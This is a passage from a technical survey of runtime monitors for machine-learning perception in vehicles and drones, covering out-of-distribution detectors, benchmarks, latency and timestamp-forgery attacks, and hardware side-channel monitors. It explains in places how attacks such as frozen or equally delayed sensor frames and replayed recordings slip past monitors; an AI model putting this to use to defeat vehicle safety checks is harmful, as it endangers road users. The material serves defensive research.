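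A learned monitor does not fit this scheme. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, observe that failures of machine learning models are too easy to find for anyone to consider such a model possibly perfect. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modeling the Probability of Failure on Demand*, extend the argument to a "quasi-perfect" channel, but a neural network that misses a fifth of all spoofs falls far short of that too. The scheme suits a short program that engineers can verify completely, such as one that checks a deadline, a speed limit or a distance.

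Spoofing can defeat even such a program, because a verified rule gives the wrong answer if it receives a false distance. Suppose a car's planner breaks a safety rule once in 10,000 hours and its monitor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect. The product is one undetected failure in 10 million hours. If the planner and monitor rely on the same LiDAR and an attacker forges its scans once in 100,000 hours, M is a hundred times larger than the product. The attack rate is little more than a guess, since an attacker who succeeds once may then attack every day. Further verification of the monitor would not change M. Lowering M requires evidence from a source that the attacker does not control.

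## Tests on recorded data of monitors for inputs, internal activations and outputs

Most published tests of monitors use recorded images. Researchers take a trained network and two collections of images, one ordinary and one that the monitor should reject, and measure how well the monitor's scores separate the two collections. The results depend on both the algorithm and the researchers' choice of images.

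### Monitors that read the input

The simplest input monitors set limits on brightness, and engineers can add limits on contrast (how widely pixel values spread) and sharpness (how much neighbouring pixels differ). If the limits for each property exclude the lowest 0.5 percent and the highest 0.5 percent of training images, a monitor that checks all three will reject between 1 and 3 percent of ordinary images, depending on how often the same image breaks several limits.

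Such limits take little computation and are easy to explain, but they may not match the point where the model starts to fail. Guérin and colleagues brightened the test images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, in three steps. A network's accuracy fell from 93.7 percent to 80.4, 55.2 and 37.9 percent, with no obvious place to set a limit.

A second kind of input monitor uses reconstruction error. An autoencoder is a pair of networks: one compresses an image x into a short list of numbers, and the other rebuilds an image x̂ from that list. Engineers train the pair on ordinary images to make the squared difference ‖x − x̂‖² small. At runtime this difference is the monitor's score, on the assumption that the pair can rebuild only images like those it was trained on. This assumption can fail, because a blank wall is easy to rebuild even if no training image showed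 one, and a crowded but ordinary street is hard to rebuild. Small deliberate changes to an image also add little error. *Adversarial Attack Detection using Normalizing Flows* (Gasimov, 2026), a bachelor's thesis from Karlsruhe, tested a variational autoencoder, a probabilistic version of this design, on traffic signs altered to fool a classifier. Its AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.70.

Density models estimate how probable an image is under the distribution of the training images. A normalizing flow does this with an invertible network g, which turns an image x into an equally long list of numbers z. Training adjusts g until the lists for ordinary images follow a standard normal distribution, whose density p_Z is known. The density of the image is then

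log p(x) = log p_Z(g(x)) + log |det J(x)|

where J(x) is the matrix of partial derivatives of g at x, and its determinant measures how much g stretches the space around the image. To keep the determinant cheap, a typical layer leaves half of the numbers unchanged and uses them to compute a scale and a shift for the other half. The log determinant of that layer is just the sum of the logarithms of the scales. The monitor's score is −log p(x), and engineers can set the threshold at a high percentile of the scores of ordinary images that they kept out of training.

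An image can have a high density and still look abnormal. In a toy model of a small colour image, 3,072 pixel values vary independently around their averages with standard deviation 1. The log density falls by half the squared distance from the average image. That squared distance is about 3,072 for a typical sample and almost never below 2,700. The average image itself, a featureless blur, is at distance zero, so its log density is about 1,536 higher than that of a typical sample. It has the highest density of any image, yet practically no sample resembles it, because there is so little volume near the average compared with further out. A monitor that rejects only low-density images would accept the blur.

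Real flows have a related weakness. Much of the density they assign to an image depends on how predictable each pixel is from its neighbours, so a smooth picture of something strange can get a higher density than a detailed picture of a familiar street. Rejecting images with unusually high or unusually low density catches the blurred image in the toy example, but it misses a strange image with typical density.

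### Monitors that read activations

Many neurons output zero unless their input is positive, so a layer of them produces a pattern of active and inactive neurons. An activation-pattern monitor stores the patterns that occurred in training for each class. Suppose a layer has four neurons and stop signs produced the patterns 1101 and 1100. If the network classifies a new image as a stop sign but the pattern is 0011, it differs from the nearest stored pattern in three places, and the monitor raises an alarm. The patterns don't record how strongly each neuron responded. Storing them as a logical formula can also take a lot of memory. In *Outside the Box*, Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) built such a formula for a layer of 40 neurons, but ran out of memory on a machine with 8 GB when they tried a layer of 84.

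Henzinger and colleagues proposed storing boxes instead. Their method works as follows:

1. Run the network on the training images and record the activations of one layer for each image that it classifies correctly.
2. Within each class, group similar activations into clusters.
3. For each cluster, store the lowest and highest value of every neuron. These limits form a box.
4. At runtime, accept the network's answer only if the new activations lie inside a box of the predicted class.

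Their worked example has two classes, here called A and B, and a layer of two neurons. The training images of class A give the activations (0.30, 0.45), (0.38, 0.51), (0.40, 0.48) and (0.52, 0.48). With a single cluster, the box for A runs from 0.30 to 0.52 for the first neuron and from 0.45 to 0.51 for the second. The box for B runs from 0 to 0.04 for the first neuron and from 0.27 to 0.39 for the second.

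Suppose the network assigns four new images to class A. The monitor accepts the answer for the image with activations (0.45, 0.47), which are inside the box for A. It rejects (0.20, 0.40), which is outside both boxes, and (0.02, 0.30), which is inside the box for B instead of A. It accepts (0.31, 0.46), in a corner of the box for A. Corners like this are a weakness in layers with hundreds of neurons, where most of a box may be far from any training image. Smaller clusters reduce the empty space but cause more false alarms. For example, an ordinary image at (0.53, 0.48) would fall just outside the box for A, though widening every box by 10 percent would admit it.

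The box monitor gives only a yes or no. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) replaces this with a score, either the number of limits the activations break or the total distance by which they break them. In the example, (0.53, 0.48) breaks one limit by 0.01, while (0.20, 0.40) breaks two by a total of 0.15, so engineers can tolerate the first and reject the second. For image networks, the method also summarises each filter in a layer by its lowest response, its highest response and the share of positions in the image where it is active. With separate limits for every position, the monitor would react whenever an object moved sideways.

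The Mahalanobis monitor replaces boxes with ellipses. It computes the average activations μ_c for each class c and one covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the activations vary around those averages. The score for new activations h is the smallest value over all classes of

(h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

The score measures distance in units of normal variation. If two uncorrelated neurons have standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.3, a deviation of 0.3 contributes 9 to the score for the first neuron and 1 for the second. The method is compact, but it assumes that every class forms a cloud of roughly the same elliptical shape, an assumption that Yahiaoui and colleagues note may not hold in deep networks.

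A nearest-neighbour monitor makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution of activations. It stores the activations of the training images and scores a new image by the distance from its activations to, for example, the twentieth-nearest stored set. This requires memory and search time. Storing 2,048 activations for each of a million training images takes about 8 GB at 32-bit precision.

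### Monitors that read the output

A classifier first computes a raw score z_i, called a logit, for each class i. The softmax function turns these into numbers that add up to 1:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The oldest output monitor raises an alarm when the largest class probability, called the maximum softmax probability, is low. The monitor needs no training, but networks often assign high probabilities to kinds of input that were absent from their training data. Henzinger and colleagues trained a network on three kinds of clothing and tested it on a fourth. Most images of the fourth kind also received a probability close to 1 for one of the three known classes, so the monitor needed thresholds as high as 0.9 or 0.99.

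The energy score uses the logits before softmax discards their overall level:

E = −log Σ_j exp(z_j)

Logits of (5, 1, 0) and (1, −3, −4) both give a maximum probability of 0.976, because softmax depends only on the differences between them. Their energies are −5.02 and −1.02. The second image is more suspicious by this measure because no class has a high logit.

Conformal prediction converts such scores into a list of possible answers with a statistical guarantee. Suppose engineers have 99 labelled images not used in training. For each image, they compute 1 minus the probability that the network assigned to the correct class, then sort the results. If the 90th smallest is 0.7, the list for a new image contains every class with a probability of at least 0.3. If the new image comes from the same source as the 99, the list has at least a 90 percent chance of including the correct class. A monitor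 can raise an alarm unless the list has exactly one entry.

The guarantee holds only on average, so it would still be met if the list were right for 99 percent of dry scenes and 63 percent of rainy ones, with rain in a quarter of all scenes. It no longer holds when the source of the data changes, as happens under attack. The sorting step is also useful beyond classifiers because it can set the threshold for any score described above. For example, if a monitor raises an alarm only when an image scores above the 95th smallest score of 99 ordinary images, it will reject on average at most 5 percent of further images from the same source. This limits false alarms but doesn't guarantee how many bad images the monitor catches.

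Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues, in *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (2025), check answers against earlier answers. Their monitor raises an alarm when two similar inputs have received dissimilar outputs. For inputs x and x′ with outputs y and y′, it requires that

if d(x, x′) ≤ ε, then d(y, y′) ≤ δ

where d measures distance and engineers choose the limits ε and δ. The monitor stores every past input and output, searches for past inputs within ε of the new one, and reports those whose outputs differ by more than δ. To keep the search fast, it can hold older inputs in an index that it rebuilds only occasionally, and compare the newest ones directly. With direct comparison alone, a check took about 4 milliseconds in a stream of 20,000 CIFAR-10 images. For 10,000 larger photographs it took about a quarter of a second and 64 GB of memory.

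Gupta and colleagues mixed deliberately altered images into these streams and ran the worst and best networks from a public ranking of robustness. The worst network violated the condition almost five times as often as the best on CIFAR-10, and about four times as often on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. They also applied the monitor to decisions about people in COMPAS, a data set about criminal defendants. There, 55.4 percent of one model's decisions conflicted with an earlier decision about a similar person, and 40.6 percent still did after training for fairness.

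The monitor can detect an altered image only if a similar image came earlier and received a different answer. It cannot determine which of the two answers is wrong, and it never detects a mistake that the model makes every time. When Gupta and colleagues used a second neural network to judge similarity, the violation rate mostly fell as they corrupted the images more heavily. They suspect that the corrupted images were too different from the originals to count as similar. The monitor can therefore miss the most heavily corrupted images, so another monitor has to catch them.

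### How benchmarks score them

Most recent papers compare OOD detectors on the OpenOOD benchmark. It provides trained classifiers, which the monitors may observe but not change, and fixed collections of unusual images. It divides these collections into "near" ones, which resemble the known classes, and "far" ones, which differ more (Genç et al., 2026, *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*). For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the near collections show other kinds of animals and objects in a similar style. The far ones include handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and landscapes.

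Yahiaoui and colleagues compared more than twenty monitors on this test. The table gives the average AUROC for those described above, including their own distance-based box scores.

| Monitor | Monitored surface | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | Output | 0.880 | 0.907 |
| Energy | Output | 0.876 | 0.912 |
| Mahalanobis distance | Activations | 0.842 | 0.897 |
| Nearest neighbours | Activations | 0.906 | 0.930 |
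| Graded boxes | Activations | 0.907 | 0.952 |

Graded boxes clearly lead on the far collections. On the near ones, they match nearest neighbours and beat the oldest output monitor by less than 0.03 AUROC. Adding activations from earlier layers generally improved detection of far images, but on CIFAR-100 it lowered the AUROC for near images from 0.796 to 0.762. Early layers respond to edges and colours, which near images share with ordinary ones.

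A monitor with an AUROC of 0.906 would still be hard to use in a car. To catch 95 percent of the near images, the nearest-neighbour monitor has to reject 34 percent of ordinary images, and the softmax monitor 48 percent. Papers call this rejection rate FPR95, but they do not all define it the same way. *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026) sets the monitor to accept 95 percent of ordinary images and reports the share of unusual images that it also accepts. The two definitions can give considerably different numbers for the same monitor.

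Detectors built on models that match pictures with text, such as CLIP, have raised the scores further. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) presents a detector based on CLIP. With CIFAR-10 as the ordinary data, its AUROC is 1.000 for handwritten digits and 0.918 for CIFAR-100, where graded boxes reach 0.897. With ImageNet as the ordinary data, it scores 0.967 on textures but 0.842 on NINCO, a near collection. Digits and textures are therefore close to solved, but images that resemble the known classes remain difficult. Part of the advantage may come from CLIP's enormous training set, which includes most everyday objects.

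Finding unfamiliar objects within a scene is harder than classifying whole images. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) tests monitors on object detectors, which draw a box around each object they recognise. With a detector trained on the everyday classes of the PASCAL VOC collection, the softmax monitor found 11.0 percent of the unfamiliar objects in one near collection, and the energy monitor found 3.0 percent. The best of the three output scores compared found 16.5 percent. A monitor of this type scores only the boxes that the detector draws, so it misses any unfamiliar object that the detector treats as background.

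### Unusual images and wrong answers

These benchmark scores all measure whether a monitor recognises unusual images. Guérin and colleagues asked how much safety even a perfect detector of unusual images would provide. Nobody has such a detector, but researchers can simulate one exactly in a test because they know which collection each image came from.

The CIFAR-10 network from the brightness test, for example, misclassifies 6.3 percent of ordinary images, or 630 of 10,000. A perfect OOD detector accepts all 630 because they are ordinary. The table shows the effect of adding unusual images to those 10,000.

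| Unusual images added | Errors caught | Errors missed | Share of errors caught | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 of new classes | 10,000 | 630 | 94% | 0 |
| 10,000 brightened (second step) | 4,480 | 630 | 88% | 5,520 |
| 100 of new classes | 100 | 630 | 14% | 0 |

The network always misclassifies an image of a new class, because it has no correct answer to give. It may still classify a brightened image correctly, so the perfect detector rejects 5,520 correct answers in the second row. The last row is closer to ordinary driving, where most frames are familiar. In that row, the detector catches every unusual image but misses six out of seven errors.

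Guérin and colleagues ran the full experiment with three sets of ordinary images, each paired with nine unusual sets: three with new classes, three with altered brightness, blur or pixelation, and three with adversarial attacks. They used two network designs, for a total of 54 scenarios. For new classes, the perfect detector caught less than 93 percent of the errors in the median scenario. It did worse on altered and attacked images, where it also rejected many correct answers.

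The researchers then compared six real monitors, including boxes, Mahalanobis distance, softmax and energy, and found that the ranking depended on the task. The box monitor caught clearly more of the model's errors than the others, but it showed no such advantage at recognising unusual (OOD) images. A team that chose its monitor by OOD scores could therefore miss the one that catches the most errors. However, the comparison overstates the performance of every monitor that needs a threshold, because the researchers chose each threshold knowing the test answers.

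Monitors usually learn what is normal from all the training images, including those the network misclassifies. In the same experiments, leaving those images out raised the average share of errors caught by a simple box monitor from 75 to 77 percent, while the share of alarms that were correct stayed at about 68 percent. One network misclassified only 127 of its 50,000 training images, but such outliers can greatly enlarge a box.

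Some later work focuses on detecting the model's errors. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) studies how to choose thresholds and counts a monitor as good if it rejects wrong answers and accepts right ones, whatever the image looks like. Dario and colleagues describe monitors designed and tested to detect errors, which combine boxes with Gaussian models. They also describe a detector for traffic signs that the main model has missed.

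*Trust Your Generator* (2024) trains the monitor on examples of failure. A generator rebuilds the image from the classifier's activations, and the monitor takes the original image, the rebuilt image and the activations as input. If the classifier has misclassified the image, the rebuilt image should differ from the original. The training examples include misclassified images, unfamiliar objects, adversarial attacks, and ordinary images that the researchers blurred, rotated or brightened until the classifier failed. The test images come from the same collections as the training images, so a good result is weak evidence that the monitor would detect kinds of failure missing from its training data.

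Tests can also measure a monitor's effect on the whole system. Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet (2022), in *Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing*, used 70 recorded aerial photographs and added simulated camera faults and bad weather. A network labelled each photograph, a program proposed landing areas, and a monitor could reject them. One monitor ran the network several times with randomly chosen neurons switched off and treated differences between the answers as a sign of uncertainty. The researchers used the true labels to score the area the drone would have chosen, and gave the worst possible score to any area containing a road, a car or a building. The complete system appeared much safer than the default of opening a parachute on the spot.

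Not all tests have moved to scoring monitors on the classifier's errors. The OpenOOD comparisons of 2026 still score monitors on how well they recognise unusual images. *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* also uses a "full-spectrum" version, in which drawings and corrupted photographs of known classes count as ordinary. This version penalises monitors that reject every change of style, but it counts a corrupted photograph as ordinary even if the classifier gets it wrong. The categories of unusual data are still worth keeping because, as Ferreira and colleagues point out, a monitor may catch errors well under one threat and poorly under another. A test should therefore include every threat that the safety analysis identifies.

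### Flow monitors for traffic signs

Gasimov compared two monitors, both normalizing flows trained on clean traffic signs. One models the image alone, and the other models the image together with the classifier's activations. Gasimov reasoned that altered images might have ordinary pixel statistics but still produce odd activations. Because the activations are computed from the image, the data-processing inequality implies that they could at best make evidence already in the image easier to find.

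The tests covered six classifiers, four collections of signs and three attacks. The attacks change every pixel by up to a tenth of the full range, in whatever direction misleads the classifier. The strongest attack cut one classifier's accuracy on American signs from 99.85 to 0.65 percent.

The flow with activations from the classifier's first layer has a higher AUROC than the input-only flow in 39 of the 72 combinations, so the thesis's tables do not support Gasimov's conclusion that the input-only flow is strictly superior. The flow with activations does better in 15 of 18 combinations on American signs, 15 of 18 on Slovenian signs, 9 of 18 on synthetic signs and none on German signs. Its AUROC is sometimes much higher, as with the strongest attack on one classifier for Slovenian signs, where it scores 0.979 and the input-only flow scores 0.801. On German signs, the input-only flow's AUROC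 is higher by less than 0.025 for five of the six classifiers.

Two other findings are firmer. Detection became worse for all six classifiers when the activations came from deeper layers. Gasimov explains that a successful attack makes the deep activations resemble those of the wrong class, so they look normal for that class. The input-only flow was also faster than the joint one. One classifier took 0.62 milliseconds per image by itself, 0.92 with the input-only flow and 10.98 with the joint flow.

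Output monitors did badly in many of these tests because the attacks act directly on the output. On synthetic signs, the softmax monitor had an AUROC of 0.19 for one classifier and attack, far below chance, because the classifier was usually more confident about the altered signs than about the genuine ones. The input-only flow scored 0.997 on the same images, which is strong evidence that changes of this size leave traces in the pixels. This result may not carry over to subtler attacks, such as those in Gupta and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, which allowed less than a third as much change per pixel.

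### What recorded data cannot show

The choice of unusual images strongly affects the test results. In the comparison by Yahiaoui and colleagues, a version of the Mahalanobis monitor that combines several layers has an almost perfect AUROC of 0.98 when CIFAR-100 is the ordinary data and handwritten digits are the unusual data. When landscapes replace the digits, the AUROC drops to 0.42, which is worse than guessing. The choice of images can also affect the monitor's design. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) notes that researchers developed and tuned most methods on natural photographs, and it retunes them for each benchmark, using a sample of unusual images where possible. Engineers preparing for an unknown threat would not have such a sample.

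A recording also stays the same whatever the monitor does. In a moving car, an alarm may trigger the brakes, which changes every later image. Benchmarks that score images one at a time do not measure this effect.

These tests also don't include anyone trying to get past the monitor. The attacks on traffic signs target only the classifier, and Gasimov lists adaptive attackers, who would target the flow as well, as an open weakness. A spoofer may not need to alter any data. A genuine recording of an empty street, replayed while somebody is crossing, would count as ordinary data in every benchmark described here.

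## Experiments on timing and hardware signals

A replayed recording can match genuine data pixel for pixel, but monitors can still check when it arrives and how the chip behaves while processing it. Timing monitors check whether computations finish by their deadlines and whether sensor data are as recent as their timestamps indicate. Hardware monitors check a chip's power draw, event counters or electromagnetic emissions for signs of a manipulated input.

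### Watchdogs

A watchdog is a timer that runs independently of the program it guards. The program must reset the timer before it expires; otherwise, the watchdog triggers the fallback. Suppose a camera delivers 30 images a second, which leaves about 33 milliseconds for each. If the fallback needs 5 milliseconds to take over, the watchdog must expire within 28 milliseconds.

Engineers can verify such a timer completely, but it does not examine the answer. A wrong list of objects passes if it is ready after 20 milliseconds. (Other designs monitor a window of past and future moments instead of a single deadline.)

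For AI services, *Securing AI Systems* (2025) describes a similar cutoff, which stops processing and returns an error when an input exceeds a limit on time or energy. This keeps a single request from overloading the service. A car also needs a fallback, because it must keep steering after processing stops. An attacker who can make every image slow to process can keep the car on that fallback for as long as the attack lasts.

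### Inputs that slow a model down

A latency attack slows a system down. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, a survey by Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), notes that the model's answer may not change, so a monitor that checks only answers may miss the attack. Limits on the number or size of requests may not help either, since a single input of ordinary size can be enough to cause the slowdown.

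These attacks work on systems whose workload depends on the content of the input. A language model, for example, needs more computation to write a longer answer. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026) reports that the first "sponge examples", inputs designed to maximise a model's workload, increased language models' energy use and running time by a factor of about 30. One such input increased a commercial translation service's response time from about a millisecond to several seconds.

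Many object detectors have a similar weakness. They propose far more boxes than there are objects, then remove duplicates by comparing the boxes with each other, a step called non-maximum suppression. Going from 100 boxes to 1,000 raises the number of pairs from 4,950 to 499,500. Earlier attacks altered images to make the detector propose many phantom boxes, which slowed it by up to ten times.

Newer detectors do not need this step and do the same amount of work for every image. *TrackFlood* (Gu, Singh-Smith et al., 2026) tested whether this makes the whole system safe from latency attacks. A detector usually passes its results to a tracker, which matches them with objects from earlier frames. For T tracked objects and D new detections, the tracker fills in a table with T × D entries. With ten of each, the table has 100 entries. If an attack adds 50 phantom detections, the table grows to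 600 entries, and if the tracker starts following the phantoms, it grows to 3,600 in the next frame. Finding the best match in this table can take even longer than filling it in.

The attackers in this experiment knew the detector's internal workings and could alter the digital image. For each detector, they computed one pattern from recorded drives in the KITTI collection, then added it unchanged to frames from other drives. The system ran on a small computer designed for vehicles and robots, with a deadline of 33 milliseconds per frame.

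When the pattern changed each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels, too little for people to see, the whole system took 1.09 to 1.47 times as long as usual with a tracker called ByteTrack and missed no deadlines. At 32 levels, the slowdown with one detector reached a factor of 6.9, and 62 percent of frames missed the deadline. With two other trackers, the attack slowed the system by a factor of more than 13, and it missed every deadline.

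The severe slowdowns therefore required a change of about an eighth of the full brightness range. Gasimov's input monitors often detected somewhat smaller changes on traffic signs. If such monitors work as well on street scenes, an attacker's pattern that is faint enough to pass the input monitor may be too weak to make the system late. The experiment did not include an input monitor, so this is untested.

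The detector's running time never changed by more than about 1 percent, even while it produced dozens of phantoms, so a timer on the detector alone would have missed the attack. The timer has to cover the whole chain from image to tracked objects. Even then, a deadline check would not have detected the 1.47-fold slowdown. A monitor that compares each frame's running time with the usual one could have detected it, but it might also raise an alarm whenever the car enters a crowded street.

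The survey by Gu and colleagues stresses that whether a slowdown becomes dangerous depends on how much time the system has to spare. Suppose a detector takes 12 milliseconds and a tracker takes 2. If an attack makes the tracker five times slower, the total rises from 14 to 22 milliseconds, which still meets the deadline. Adding a 15-millisecond step that corrects for camera motion brings the total under attack to 37 milliseconds, which misses it. In *TrackFlood*, a tracker with such a step had a small relative slowdown because the step takes the same time with or without phantoms, but it missed some deadlines even under the weakest attack.

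A system can also limit its work instead of detecting the attack. The survey distinguishes caps on what enters a computationally heavy step from caps on what leaves it. A tracker that reports at most 50 objects still has to match all 240 detections if the cap applies only to its output. In *TrackFlood*, Gu and colleagues capped the detections entering the tracker, which largely restored the normal running time but also removed many detections from unaltered images. Keeping only the most confident detections may not solve this, because the attacker can influence the detector's confidence in the phantoms.

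### Old data with new timestamps

A system can meet every deadline and still work with old data. *On the Fragility of Multimodal Perception to Temporal Misalignment in Autonomous Driving* (Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues, 2025) describes DejaVu, an attack that exploits this weakness. The attacker gains access to the car's internal network, for example through a maintenance port or a flaw in the entertainment system, then either disrupts the protocol that synchronizes the sensors' clocks or rewrites the timestamps on messages. The attack leaves the recorded images and scans unchanged.

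The researchers simulated the attack on recorded drives by replacing the current image or scan with one from up to five frames earlier. The table gives the average precision for cars, a score from 0 to 100 that is lower when a detector misses cars or reports cars that aren't there. MVXNet and BEVFusion are detectors that fuse camera and LiDAR data, and nuScenes is a collection of drives in Boston and Singapore.

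| Sensor delayed by one frame | MVXNet on KITTI | BEVFusion on nuScenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1 | 88.8 |
| Camera | Almost unchanged | About 82 |
| LiDAR | 9.7 | 30.5 |
| Both | About 10 | 9.6 |

One frame of LiDAR delay cut MVXNet's score for cars by 88.5 percent. The score fell from 87.6 to 34.2 for pedestrians and from 73.2 to 32.9 for cyclists. Both detectors rely mainly on LiDAR to locate objects, so having a second sensor did little to reduce the drop in scores.

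Part of this collapse probably comes from how the benchmark scores positions. A vehicle moving at 10 metres per second and scanning ten times a second gets one metre closer to a parked car between scans. If the detector draws a four-metre box from the old scan, that box and the true one overlap by three metres out of a combined five, or 60 percent. KITTI's standard rule for cars requires 70 percent, so the detection counts as both a missed car and a false detection. The detector has still found the car, but places it a metre too far away. That error matters for braking, but less than a reader might assume from a score of 9.7.

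Tracking depended more on the camera. Delaying the images by three frames lowered a standard tracking score for cars by 73 percent. When both sensors had random delays of up to five frames, the score fell by 60.5 percent, but when both were exactly five frames late, it fell by only 1.4 percent. An equal delay preserves the order of the frames and the match between the sensors, so the tracker can follow every object correctly even though its output is half a second out of date. A car moving at 20 metres per second travels 10 metres in that time.

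### How AION compares two streams

A forged timestamp can look regular, so a monitor has to check the age of the data from their content. *Detecting Temporal Misalignment Attacks in Multimodal Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues, 2026) presents AION, a detector that does this by comparing camera data with LiDAR data.

A neural network first converts each image and each scan into a list of 256 numbers. Training pushes the cosine similarity of two lists towards 1 if the image and scan come from the same moment, and towards 0 otherwise. Neighbouring frames really do look alike, so the penalty for similarity between moments i and j has the weight

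λ = tanh(|i − j| / τ)

With τ = 3, the weight is 0.32 for neighbouring frames and almost 1 for frames ten steps apart.

At runtime, AION keeps the latest w images and scans and arranges their similarities in a matrix S, with one row per image and one column per scan. If the sensors are synchronized, the high values lie on the diagonal. Dynamic time warping, a standard method for aligning two sequences, then finds the path from the top left corner to the bottom right with the largest total similarity. The path may move right, down or diagonally. The method starts at the top left and computes the best total for each cell by adding the cell's own similarity to the largest of the best totals already computed for its neighbors above, to the left and to the upper left.

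In the 2025 version, the anomaly score is w minus the best total for the bottom right cell, so a lower total is more suspicious.

The table shows three cases with w = 3, assuming that an image and a scan have similarity 1 if they come from the same moment and 0 otherwise. Each row lists one image's similarity to the first, second and third scans.

| | Sensors in step | Camera one frame late | Both frozen on one frame |
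|---|---|---|---|
| First image | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Second image | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Third image | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Best total | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Anomaly score | 0 | 1 | −2 |

When the sensors are synchronized, the best path follows the diagonal and its values add up to 3. When the camera is late, the high values lie one row lower, so the best path goes down, then diagonally, then right. Its values add up to only 2, which raises the anomaly score to 1.

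If an attacker freezes both sensors on the same moment, every image matches every scan. The best path then runs along two edges of the matrix, through five cells, for a total of 5. The anomaly score drops to −2, so the attack looks less suspicious than normal driving. If both sensors instead keep updating but are one frame late, the matrix is the same as in normal driving, and the score is 0.

### AION's results

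Shahriar and colleagues tested AION on recorded drives from KITTI and nuScenes with seven kinds of timing attack. The table gives the AUROC for four of them.

| Attack | KITTI, camera only | KITTI, both | nuScenes, camera only | nuScenes, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen frames | 0.97 | 0.13 | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| Frames in reverse order | 0.94 | 0.52 | 0.96 | 0.51 |
| Slowly growing delay | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
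| Random old frames | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

AION's AUROC averages about 0.95 over all seven attacks when only one sensor is attacked, whether it is the camera or the LiDAR. AION also does well when both sensors are late by different amounts, because their data still don't match. It fails when the attacker manipulates both sensors in the same way.

An AUROC of 0.13 is far worse than guessing and means that AION usually ranks the attacked windows as less suspicious than normal ones, for the reason the frozen matrix illustrates. Reversing the scores would turn 0.13 into 0.87, but the monitor would then miss most of the other attacks. Raising an alarm for unusually high similarity as well would not help much, because a car waiting at a red light also records nearly identical frames.

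The paper's abstract gives an AUROC of 0.9195 for "most" attacks on both sensors. This average excludes frozen and reversed frames, and including them lowers it to about 0.75. Because an attacker can choose the attack, the scores of 0.13 and 0.10 on those two attacks are more relevant to security than either average.

For this reason, Shahriar and colleagues propose that future work add data from inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation, or from the vehicle's control network, which carries signals such as wheel speed. If the wheels turn while the camera and LiDAR show a motionless street, the monitor can reject the frozen data. An equal delay in the camera and LiDAR data is harder to detect this way. On a straight road at constant speed, the wheels turn at the same rate now as half a second ago, so the mismatch appears only when the car brakes, accelerates or turns. The extra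 signals would also need a separate path, since an attacker who can forge camera timestamps on the network may be able to forge wheel speeds too.

AION performs less well at a fixed threshold. With a false positive rate below 1 percent, it detected between 25 and 49 percent of attacked windows on nuScenes when one sensor was out of sync, and 0.3 percent when both were frozen. The chance of detecting a long attack at some point is higher than these rates, because the attack spans many windows.

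For reversed KITTI frames, the paper reports a detection rate of 100 percent on both sensors at this threshold. That would require an AUROC of at least 0.99, but the reported AUROC is 0.52, so one of these figures must be wrong. The researchers describe the detection rates as preliminary.

AION clearly outperformed a simpler monitor that looks for irregular gaps between timestamps. The simpler monitor's AUROC was often below 0.8 on KITTI and below 0.7 on nuScenes, and an attacker could defeat it by spacing the forged timestamps evenly. AION is also fast enough to be practical, adding about 3.3 milliseconds per frame on an older graphics card.

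The researchers also connected several Raspberry Pi computers through an automotive network and replayed KITTI data over it. The anomaly score rose when they shifted the clocks and fell again afterwards. The computer accepted pairs of images and scans up to 0.1 seconds apart, a whole frame at ten messages a second. A tolerance that wide may allow the delay that sharply lowered MVXNet's score, even if all the timestamps are correct.

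### What a chip's emissions and power draw reveal

A slightly altered image can activate different neurons from an ordinary one, and a chip's power use depends partly on the numbers it processes. Several groups have therefore tried to detect altered images from hardware signals, without access to the image or the network's activations. Such a monitor can run on separate equipment, where an attacker who has taken over the main computer cannot simply switch it off.

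The strength of the signal depends on the chip. Some accelerators skip multiplications by zero, so an image that activates more neurons takes more time and energy to process. Gu and colleagues note in their survey that ordinary graphics processors (GPUs) generally do not skip them, which fits the constant detector times in *TrackFlood*. On a GPU, a monitor has to rely on subtler effects, such as small differences in power draw.

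*EMShepherd* (Ding, Gongye and colleagues, 2023) reports some of the best results. An electromagnetic probe recorded emissions near a programmable chip running a small network that classified pictures of clothing. Software cut each recording into segments that roughly matched the network's layers, and a separate classifier for each segment predicted the type of clothing from the emissions alone. A final check compared these predictions with the network's answer. If an attack makes the network label a sandal as trousers, the emissions still resemble those of a sandal more than those of trousers.

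The monitor learned only from unaltered pictures. At a false positive rate of 10 percent, it caught an average of 94 percent of pictures altered by one attack and 91 percent of those altered by another. It caught only 66 to 75 percent when the false answer was "T-shirt" or "shirt". Several types of clothing produce similar emissions, and the network often confuses them. The alarm came 169 milliseconds after the network had finished, too late to stop a car from acting on that frame.

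The result depended on very fast measurements. The classifier for the first segment was right 65 percent of the time at two billion samples a second, but only 32 percent at one billion. Random guessing among the ten types would be right 10 percent of the time. On a larger network with colour photographs, the recordings were longer, so the researchers had to use the lower rate. The monitor still detected nearly all altered photographs, but it raised some false alarms.

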